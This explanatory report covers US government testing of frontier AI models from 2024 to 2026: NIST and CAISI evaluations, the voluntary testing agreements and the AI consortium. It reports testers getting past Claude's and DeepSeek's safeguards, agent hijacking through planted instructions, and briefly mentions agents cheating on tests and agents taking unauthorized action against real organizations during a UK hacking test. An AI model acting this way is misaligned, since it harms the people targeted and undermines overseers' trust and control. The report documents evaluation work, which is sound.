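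VentureBeat's report relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name. The article doesn't make clear whether either of them worked at NIST, includes no quotes from NIST employees, and gives no count of those who had threatened to leave. No resignation in protest appears to be on the public record. Some NIST scientists probably did object, because Christiano's field was so far from their own, but there is little evidence of a revolt.

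Whatever their view of effective altruism, a scientist could think Christiano was honest and able and still reasonably object to his appointment, because they doubted that testing whether AI models could help someone make a weapon belonged at NIST. NIST lists "rigorous traceability" among its core strengths. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference standard, as when a laboratory can relate the reading on its scale to the definition of the kilogram. No such standard exists for how much help an AI model would give. Results also depend heavily on how testers question the model and which tools they give it, so a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

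Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was sympathetic to both sides. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work the order required on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On X he wrote that hiring someone quickly deserved celebration because the order's deadlines required speed. But he said that testing general-purpose models for "hypothetical risks" was new to NIST, and that he understood why its scientists were apprehensive. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it would make some of NIST's best scientists quit.

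Kaushik slightly overstated how well the order supported his case. Biden assigned the broad study of how AI could help people make such weapons to the Department of Homeland Security, and told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats. NIST's tasks were mainly in biosecurity, cybersecurity and general methods for testing models. Christiano's expertise in machine learning made him a strong candidate to design tests, but he would have needed biologists and chemists to tell him which answers were dangerous.

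VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but included no reply from any of them. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April and described all five new leaders as "the best in their fields". Bruce Reed, who had led the work on the order, defended bringing in experts from civil society, industry and science. Locascio said she was "very pleased" to welcome the group and that they would help establish the "measurement science" behind safe AI. She may have chosen those words to reassure her own staff. But as an official under Raimondo, she could hardly have criticized the appointments in public, so her welcome is weak evidence of opinion inside the agency.

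### His time in the post

Besides running tests, Christiano was to contribute to guidance on how to conduct them and how developers could reduce the risks they found. When Raimondo announced his appointment, he had just over 100 days before NIST's deadline for its guidance on red-teaming. The institute had very little money at the time. On the day of VentureBeat's report, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had announced up to $10 million to set it up.

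The public record doesn't establish how the government employed Christiano. The title of his NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), includes a tag that seems to mark federal employees. This fits a federal appointment better than a loan from a nonprofit, but it doesn't rule out a loan. VentureBeat described the position as non-political, so he would not automatically have had to leave when Biden did.

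No reliable public source gives the date of Christiano's departure or the reason for it. His NIST profile still lists him as head of AI safety under the institute's original name, but NIST last updated it on April 29, 2024, less than two weeks after creating it, so it does not show whether he was still there when Kelly left in February 2025.

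## Government testing of AI models, 2024 to 2026

NIST could not compel a company to hand over a model, so the institute's tests depended on agreements with developers. The institute announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29, 2024. By late 2026 the government had published results for two American models that it tested before release and for several Chinese models that it tested after release.

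### How a voluntary agreement works

Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that these memoranda are not legally binding. Signing would still give the companies expert testing from the government, at a time when lawmakers were pushing to regulate potentially catastrophic AI risks, notably through a disputed California bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). Cooperating would also give the companies a better argument against compulsory tests.

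Developers mainly contribute access to their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after public release, along with joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. According to a March 2026 slide presentation (NIST, 2026), developers waive their terms of service so that testers can deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards, and the two sides share results confidentially to improve both the safeguards and the tests. The 2024 memoranda may have had different terms, since the center has renegotiated them.

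NIST's public descriptions of the agreements mention no power to delay a release. If testers find a serious problem, they can tell the developer, which decides whether to fix the model, hold it back or release it anyway. They can also warn other agencies, but those agencies would need their own legal powers to stop a company. This arrangement is much weaker than the holds on release that Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed in 2023.

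The public learns of a problem even later, if at all. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's model four weeks after release and on OpenAI's model 13 days after release, too late for anyone outside the companies and the government to use either report to argue for a delay.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST had provided insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the company later extended the cooperation to its AI agents. But any company wants to hear about flaws like these. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would strain a voluntary agreement far more, and no such case is public.

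### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institute ran its first published tests with the UK AI Safety Institute. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave the developer their initial findings before each release. Anthropic also worked with METR on an independent assessment of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

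In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, able to take a series of actions with software tools. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain the procedure in their technical report on Claude. The testers' software sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and returns the output. The model then proposes its next step, and this continues until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. The report on o1 gives a limit of 100 messages for the American hacking tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

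The institutes counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because a real user can often check whether an attempt worked and try again. This makes a large difference for tasks a model can do only some of the time. A model with a 10 percent chance on each independent attempt has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten.

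The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The scores for non-experts' tasks come from the technical reports. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models the institutes ran. An apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

| Test | Claude | Best other | o1 | Best other |
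| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks for technical non-experts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks for apprentices | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the American test of improving models, a score of 0 percent means no improvement over a simple starting point, and a score of 100 percent means matching the best human result.

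Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The UK institute's test of Claude had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36 percent is five tasks and 29 percent is four. Claude also trailed by only one task on the American challenges, 13 to 14.

Claude's scores also changed between the two reports. It solved 36 percent of the apprentice-level tasks in the first report and 46 percent in the second, where it was a comparison model for o1. On improving machine-learning models, it averaged 57 percent in the first report, but no comparison model scored above 49 percent in the second. Changes in the tasks or the testers' software probably explain these differences and make it unsafe to compare scores across reports.

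One difference, o1's ten-point lead, does look real. All the models faced the same 40 challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model did. If the models had faced different challenges, the lead could have been luck, because o1's score of 45 percent on 40 challenges has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

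For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. It gave the models five of the eight question sets, a total of 1,166 questions, on topics such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. LAB-Bench also reports scores for human experts with PhD-level knowledge. Claude did much worse than the experts on three of the sets and about as well at reading tables from research papers. It did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use software to analyze the sequences.

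The result for sequences supports alignment researchers' earlier point that testing a model without tools can understate how capable it will be in practice. The o1 test also supports this point, because o1 matched the experts on questions about cloning DNA when testers ran it 20 times and took its most common answer. Testing also showed that multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability. o1 generally did worse when the institute rewrote some of the sequence questions so that it had to supply its own answers, although many of its wrong answers were off by only one.

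Neither set of questions covered weapons. The American testers wrote that they had looked only at practical research skills, not knowledge of clearly dangerous subjects. The British institute withheld its biology findings both times. The published results therefore give little idea of how much either model would have helped someone trying to cause a pandemic, the danger Alstott had described to senators.

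The safeguard tests produced the least reassuring results. Both institutes tried to get Claude to answer harmful requests that it should have refused. The US institute used publicly known techniques and succeeded in most cases. The UK institute, which also had private techniques, could routinely get around the safeguards. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses. NIST cautioned that developers may have further protections, so a failure at this stage doesn't establish how risky the product is. The published o1 tests did not cover safeguards.

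### What the testers said they could not show

In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The tests could not have supported such a judgment. Testers had a limited period of access, while users would have months to discover better ways to prompt a model. Testers also spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to hire people for the same tasks, and a determined user could spend more.

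The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing had trouble using tools and formatting its output. It also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version. Because access was voluntary, the testers had to use what the company could provide before the release date. They adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but wrote that a version better suited to tool use might do better.

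These limits can all lead testers to underestimate a model, since more time, money or skill could reveal abilities they missed but could not remove those they found. A high score is therefore better evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. In hacking tests, the UK institute also gave a model hints or corrected its course to see how much human help it needed. It wanted to do more of this because most real attackers would work with a model rather than leave it running on its own.

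### Guidance, the memorandum and the institute's partners

The institute also drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on how developers could evaluate and reduce the risk of people misusing their models to cause harm. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

In October 2024 Biden signed the national security memorandum that his executive order had called for. It made the institute the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing of models before and after release. NIST still describes the center's role in very similar words.

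The institute also set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring in expertise that NIST lacked. This was a sensible answer to critics who had doubted that NIST was the right place to judge weapons risks. According to NIST, the center chaired the taskforce in March 2026, and the other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The members work on evaluations together and pass findings to national security officials. For the o1 test, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of how the model had approached the hacking challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

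Raimondo announced a network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute did, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI presented the change as a commitment to rigorous evidence. According to UK AISI, the members met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on international best practice for evaluations.

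### Tests of Chinese models

The center's published evaluations have concentrated on Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to study them, including whether their answers followed Chinese Communist Party talking points. The center needs no agreement with developers for most of this work because many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which its staff can download and run on their own servers. However, staff cannot begin testing these models until they are released to the public.

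The first large evaluation, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work, an attack called agent hijacking.

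DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives. This is worth measuring, but it concerns foreign influence and has little to do with mass harm.

The purpose of the comparisons had also changed. In 2024 the institute wrote that its comparisons could not reliably rank models and did not endorse any of them. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". The security figures are still useful to anyone choosing a model, and a gap of 94 to 8 percent is too large for presentation to explain. But the agency has to work harder to show that its tests are fair when its secretary wants a particular winner.

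It did so in its next DeepSeek report. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put the new model about eight months behind the best American ones. The center had committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

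P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

This is the same curve that predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The center then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

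DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only about two months. The results below show why the choice of benchmarks matters. They come from the center's reports on V4 Pro and a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2. V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 42% | 44% |
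| Fixing real software problems (public) | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (public) | 71% | 39% | 32% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Advanced school mathematics (public) | 99% | 98% | 96% |

The science and mathematics tests are probably too easy to separate strong models. Another explanation is that developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public benchmarks, but the gap is also wide on the hacking benchmark, which is public. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap for this mixture of tasks, which gives equal weight to five fields. The figure for hacking alone might be different.

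The center also published a result that favored DeepSeek. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best.

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, came out in June 2026, and the center published its results on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and about as capable at hacking as one from four months earlier. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives a more mixed account of its safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building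 working attacks without the malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

The safeguard comparison tested the models under somewhat different conditions. The center tested the public versions of the American models, with all the developers' protections on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. The comparison is fair as a measure of what a malicious user could obtain, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it the same way. Such a user can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, so the center treated its figures as a minimum.

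Later that month the center and the British body, now called the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the model's release and shortly before its weights were due to become public. In one test, models attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

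The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. Even so, the result is a large advance on December 2024, when no model could solve a challenge that took the fastest people more than 75 minutes. This progress supports the experts who argued in 2023 that the government should prepare its tests before models became dangerous. Both the center and the British institute had working methods by the time a model that anyone could download reached this level.

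### The 2026 agreements and a chemistry benchmark

On May 5, 2026, the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of American developers with such agreements to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover pre-deployment evaluations and other research. MeriTalk reported that the center had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but the center has not said publicly which terms changed. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions national security evaluations and joint work on testing methods.

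Developers may give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This helps the center measure what a model is able to do, which refusals can hide. According to the GLM-5.2 report, the center measured capabilities using versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some protections switched off.

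Those comparison scores are now among the few government results for American models that the public can see. NIST does not appear to have published a full pre-release evaluation of an American model since o1. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the White House to defend the center amid reports that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) argued that open results help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out weeks later.

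Budd's letter also describes a second, secret system. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed that month, told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The secrecy has a justification, since a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good.

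The center has continued to work publicly with private partners. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The center chose the subject, and the project grew out of a research agreement announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI has kept the data private so that developers cannot train models on it.

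The company ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark. They generally got about half of the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. The company's researchers were surprised that models often recognized a question as potentially dangerous and answered anyway. They had expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Making a usable weapon takes far more than a correct answer to a chemistry question, so the benchmark is a better measure of the models' judgment than of the damage they could do.

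### What the tests left out, and what carried over

| Subject | Joint tests, late 2024 | Published tests, September 2025 onward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Challenges lasting minutes or hours | Harder challenges, building attacks, simulated networks |
| Biology | Practical laboratory questions | Willingness to answer sensitive questions |
| Chemistry | None | 600 dual-use questions |
| AI that improves AI | Improving machine-learning models | None in the 2026 reports |
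| Safeguards | Claude only | Misuse and agent hijacking |
| Political content | None | Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Loss of control | No direct test | No direct test |
| Discrimination and privacy | None | None |

The published tests had already left out loss of control before 2025, although Biden's order had listed it as a danger. Neither joint test checked whether Claude or o1 would deceive its users or resist correction. The institutes may have tested for this privately. Loss of control was harder to test than hacking, where a program can check whether the model found the right answer.

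The tests closest to alignment researchers' concerns were on improving machine-learning models. Many of these researchers worry that AI systems will speed up AI research until people can no longer supervise it properly. The institutes gave a more modest reason for the tests, which was that a general model could help someone build a specialized one for causing harm. The center's 2026 reports still cover ordinary programming but no longer cover this kind of research, which the experts would see as the clearest loss.

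Some work related to loss of control continues under other names. The center has published research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores, a mild example of a system pursuing an aim that nobody intended. Its current mandate also covers backdoors and other covert behavior, but only in adversaries' systems. The British institute, UK AISI, has gone further, disclosing in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking test. The American center's mandate emphasizes "demonstrable risks", and after that incident it would be hard to argue that loss of control cannot be one of them.

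None of the published evaluations covered bias or privacy, so researchers in those fields had even less to lose. The 2023 plan for the institute included research on "known impacts", but the agreements and the taskforce shifted its testing toward national security under Biden. Another part of NIST runs a program on the positive and negative impacts of AI in use. The center's one test of political content reflects a concern about misinformation in Chinese models, although the Action Plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework.

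The testing methods changed less than the list of risks. The center still tests models as agents, gives them tools, and tries to measure what they can do without safeguards. It uses Inspect, the same testing software as in 2024. It published its first experiments on agent hijacking in January 2025 and later developed them into a private benchmark, which it used on GLM-5.2. Its partners include METR, RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with engineered pandemics. Some of the methods originated outside the field of catastrophic risk. The hacking challenges come from computer security competitions, and the formula for comparing models comes from educational testing.

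The standard of comparison has changed more. In 2024 the testers often compared models with human experts, which helps show what a model might add to a person's abilities. The reports on Chinese models mostly compare them with American ones, which shows who is ahead. To find out how much a model would help someone do harm, testers need an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Both 2024 reports called for such studies in biology. In November 2026 NIST published its draft on how to conduct them.

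## The AI Safety Institute Consortium of outside organizations

Institute staff tested new models themselves, but NIST wanted outside organizations to help develop the methods. On November 2, 2023, the day after Raimondo announced the institute, NIST invited them to form a consortium. In a call for participants, NIST senior adviser Jacob Taylor said the agency wanted the institute to be "highly interactive" because the technology was emerging so quickly. Raimondo launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium on February 8, 2024, with more than 200 members, according to NIST. It had more than 280 by June and more than 290 by December.

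### The research agreement

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint projects between a federal laboratory and an outside organization. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and space to these projects, but not money. Membership was therefore separate from the research grants that had worried the House Science Committee.

The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists 17 kinds of expertise that members could offer, including red-teaming, AI safety, fairness, economics and psychometrics (the science of designing tests for people). Members could also supply models, data or infrastructure, or host researchers and workshops. In return, they could join shared research projects and had regular contact with NIST's scientists and each other.

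The notice gives consortium members no vote on what NIST publishes, and NIST warned applicants that it might not use what they offered.

NIST received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium started with roughly a third as many members. NIST said it would choose among complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. If it kept to that rule, an organization's membership is very little evidence of whether officials agreed with its views.

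### Who joined

The inaugural list from NIST (2024) has 225 lines but only 224 organizations, because Humane Intelligence appears twice. The table sorts the organizations by main activity and shows how many were still on the list when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026. The counts are approximate because some organizations fit more than one row. "AI developers" here means organizations that train their own large language or image models.

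| Kind of member | February 2024 | Still listed in October 2026 | Examples from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | 19 | 13 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Other companies | 101 | 52 | Bank of America, Deere, Palantir, Pfizer |
| Universities and their research centers | 38 | 30 | Carnegie Mellon, CSET, Ohio State |
| Trade, professional and standards bodies | 21 | 17 | Frontier Model Forum, IEEE, National Retail Federation |
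| Think tanks and nonprofit research institutes | 9 | 8 | RAND, Federation of American Scientists |
| Civil-society groups | 25 | 7 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, National Fair Housing Alliance |
| Catastrophic-risk organizations | 8 | 7 | METR, Redwood Research |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1 | State of Kansas |
| Total | 224 | 135 | |

Companies made up just over half of the original members, and many had no particular connection to advanced AI. They included the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids and several regional banks.

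The eight catastrophic-risk organizations were Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, METR, Redwood Research, SaferAI and SecureBio. They made up less than 4 percent of the membership. A broader count could include RAND, CSET, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and Gladstone AI, a company that has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, which would bring the share to about 5 percent. Even on this broader count, civil-society groups outnumbered them about two to one.

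The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, was missing from the 2024 list. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* called this "an interesting omission". Musk's xAI was also absent in 2024, and both are on the 2026 list.

### The working groups and what they produced

Members worked in five groups, on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) said the groups would "sustain, scale, and implement E.O. elements", referring to Biden's executive order. The groups' subjects follow the tasks he gave NIST quite closely. Members could influence how NIST carried out those tasks, but the White House had largely chosen the subjects before they joined.

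The groups met online until December 2024, when members gathered in person at the University of Maryland, according to GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium*. The event was for members only, as Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, noted. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three main pieces of work that members presented there:

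- a voluntary template for organizations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI, based on guidance NIST had already published
- findings on how to evaluate whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology, covering what a model can do, who might misuse it and how, and how to design the tests
- an assessment of safeguards against the misuse of models that companies offer as online services

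The work on chemistry and biology was probably the most valuable to catastrophic-risk experts, because the institute's published tests left out weapons knowledge. But NIST described only what the findings were about, so it is hard to tell whether they changed any government test.

In January 2025, about 140 experts at a workshop discussed how to classify the tools that AI agents use. The workshop produced two classifications, which appeared that August in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*. One sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive its surroundings, reason or act. The other sorts them by whether the agent can change things or only read them, and by whether its surroundings are trusted.

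The second classification is more useful for judging danger. A research agent that only reads the open web might come across instructions planted by an attacker but has little power to carry them out. An agent that controls a computer while browsing the same pages could do much more damage. NIST presented both classifications as starting points for developers to adapt, and neither is binding.

The founding notice had promised that the work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, because two web pages describe the December meeting and the January workshop, but they are a small public record for a consortium with more than 290 members.

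### Influence or consultation

The consortium looks mainly consultative. NIST chose the projects and controlled the publications, and catastrophic-risk organizations had a small share of the seats.

Technical advice can still matter a lot in this field. If the institute had required more than one success in ten attempts at a hacking challenge, the same models would have looked much less dangerous. An outsider who persuaded NIST to change such a rule would have had real influence without having a vote. There is no public evidence that the consortium decided a question like this.

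The share of seats could also be misleading. Retailers and banks probably had little to contribute on engineered pathogens, so a few specialists could have led the discussion of chemical and biological misuse. The groups' attendance lists and drafts would show whether they did, but NIST does not appear to have published either.

Some of the experts had a more direct channel to the center. By March 2026, METR, RAND and SecureBio had separate agreements with it, according to NIST slides. Such agreements can give the center access to private benchmarks and let it share improved versions. An organization has more influence over what the government measures when the government uses its benchmark than when it is one of nearly 300 members in a discussion.

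### The revised agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. EMEA Tribune reprinted the article as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." It also asked one working group to develop testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position."

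All three deleted terms had been on the 2023 notice's list of expertise. Removing them changed what NIST asked members to bring but did not forbid anyone to study fairness or safety. WIRED said it was unclear whether the wording would much affect most researchers' work.

The agreement also no longer mentioned tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin or labeling synthetic content, a subject that had its own working group. WIRED did not report any deletion of chemical and biological misuse, red-teaming or capability testing. Researchers on bias and misinformation therefore seem to have lost more than catastrophic-risk experts did, even though "AI safety" was the most conspicuous phrase removed.

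One researcher at a partner organization, who spoke to WIRED anonymously for fear of reprisal, predicted that AI would become "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly". Another, who had worked with the institute, asked what it even meant for humans to flourish.

Stella Biderman, who ran the nonprofit AI developer EleutherAI, was more resigned. She said the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House" and that she wasn't surprised the institute had to rewrite the plan to survive. WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part, but the obvious source of the phrase "ideological bias" was Trump's January order on AI, which had called for systems free from it. In April, Whitford (2025) also reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive was reaching government scientists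 and their outside partners.

### From AISIC to the NIST AI Consortium

The institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, but the consortium officially kept the word for almost another year. That July, the Trump administration directed NIST in its AI Action Plan to convene the consortium to develop ways of measuring AI. NIST had expected to reopen applications in 2025 but didn't do so until May 29, 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.

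The new notice, from NIST (2026), reuses much of the old one. Both include a promise of "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". Their stated purpose changed from promoting the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" in 2023 to promoting "the development and use of AI" in 2026.

The notice also stops citing Biden's order as a justification and instead cites a 2020 law on AI research, an order Trump signed in January 2025, and the Action Plan. The change was fairly easy because NIST's power to sign research agreements comes from statute. Biden's order had supplied many of the consortium's tasks, but revoking it did not cancel the agreements.

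According to NIST's announcement, six task groups replaced the five working groups. Four deal with general methods: draft standards for testing AI, ways to annotate data on AI's risks and effects, gaps in the science of evaluation, and templates for documenting models and data. A fifth will work with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models. It aims to let intelligence analysts use the models with confidence, so it is much narrower than the earlier work on synthetic content.

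The sixth group covers chemical and biological security, and NIST described it as a restart of a group from the old consortium. This is the clearest case in the consortium of a catastrophic-risk subject surviving the change of administration. None of the six groups is specifically about loss of control.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST said they had to sign an amendment to their agreements. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, describe strict limits on publicity. Members may use one approved statement about the consortium, and "any further public statements should not be made." They may repost announcements about NIST's AI work only if NIST was the original source. Members planning outside pieces, such as op-eds, must send NIST the drafts for review and clearance. The page does not specify whether this rule covers only pieces about the consortium. If it covers AI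 policy in general, it seriously restricts any organization that criticizes the government.

NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that they had largely stopped. By October the member list had shrunk to about 190 entries, including a few duplicates. New members included the defense contractors Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX, as well as the nonprofits Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum.

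About 60 percent of the original members remained, but only 28 percent of the civil-society groups did. The AFL-CIO's institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Leadership Conference's civil rights center and UnidosUS were no longer members. EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, were also gone. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI stayed.

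NIST has not explained the departures. The new terms could have driven some advocacy groups away, since limits on public statements hamper their work more than a software company's. But nearly half of the ordinary companies left too, so objections to the administration's politics are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some organizations may have lost interest during the long pause or failed to return the paperwork. SecureBio was the only one of the eight catastrophic-risk organizations to disappear from the list, and it had its own agreement with the center as recently as March.

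## The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board

In section 4.3 of his order, Biden also told the secretary of homeland security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, with experts from companies, universities and government. The board, much smaller than NIST's consortium, was to advise the secretary and the operators of critical infrastructure on security, resilience and incident response related to the use of AI. Critical infrastructure covers 16 sectors of the economy, including energy, agriculture, transportation and defense.

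The clause on the board in the Federal Register has no deadline, unlike the tasks listed just before it. It also gives the board no role in the separate process through which agencies could have made AI guidelines for infrastructure mandatory.

### How the board was supposed to work

Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, chaired the board but had no vote on it. He could appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms and dismiss them at any time. Their duties were "solely advisory in nature", according to the notice that set out these rules, the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024).

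Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of the "sensitive nature" of its subject. The board therefore did not have to open its meetings or records to the public, and most of what outsiders know about its discussions comes from Mayorkas.

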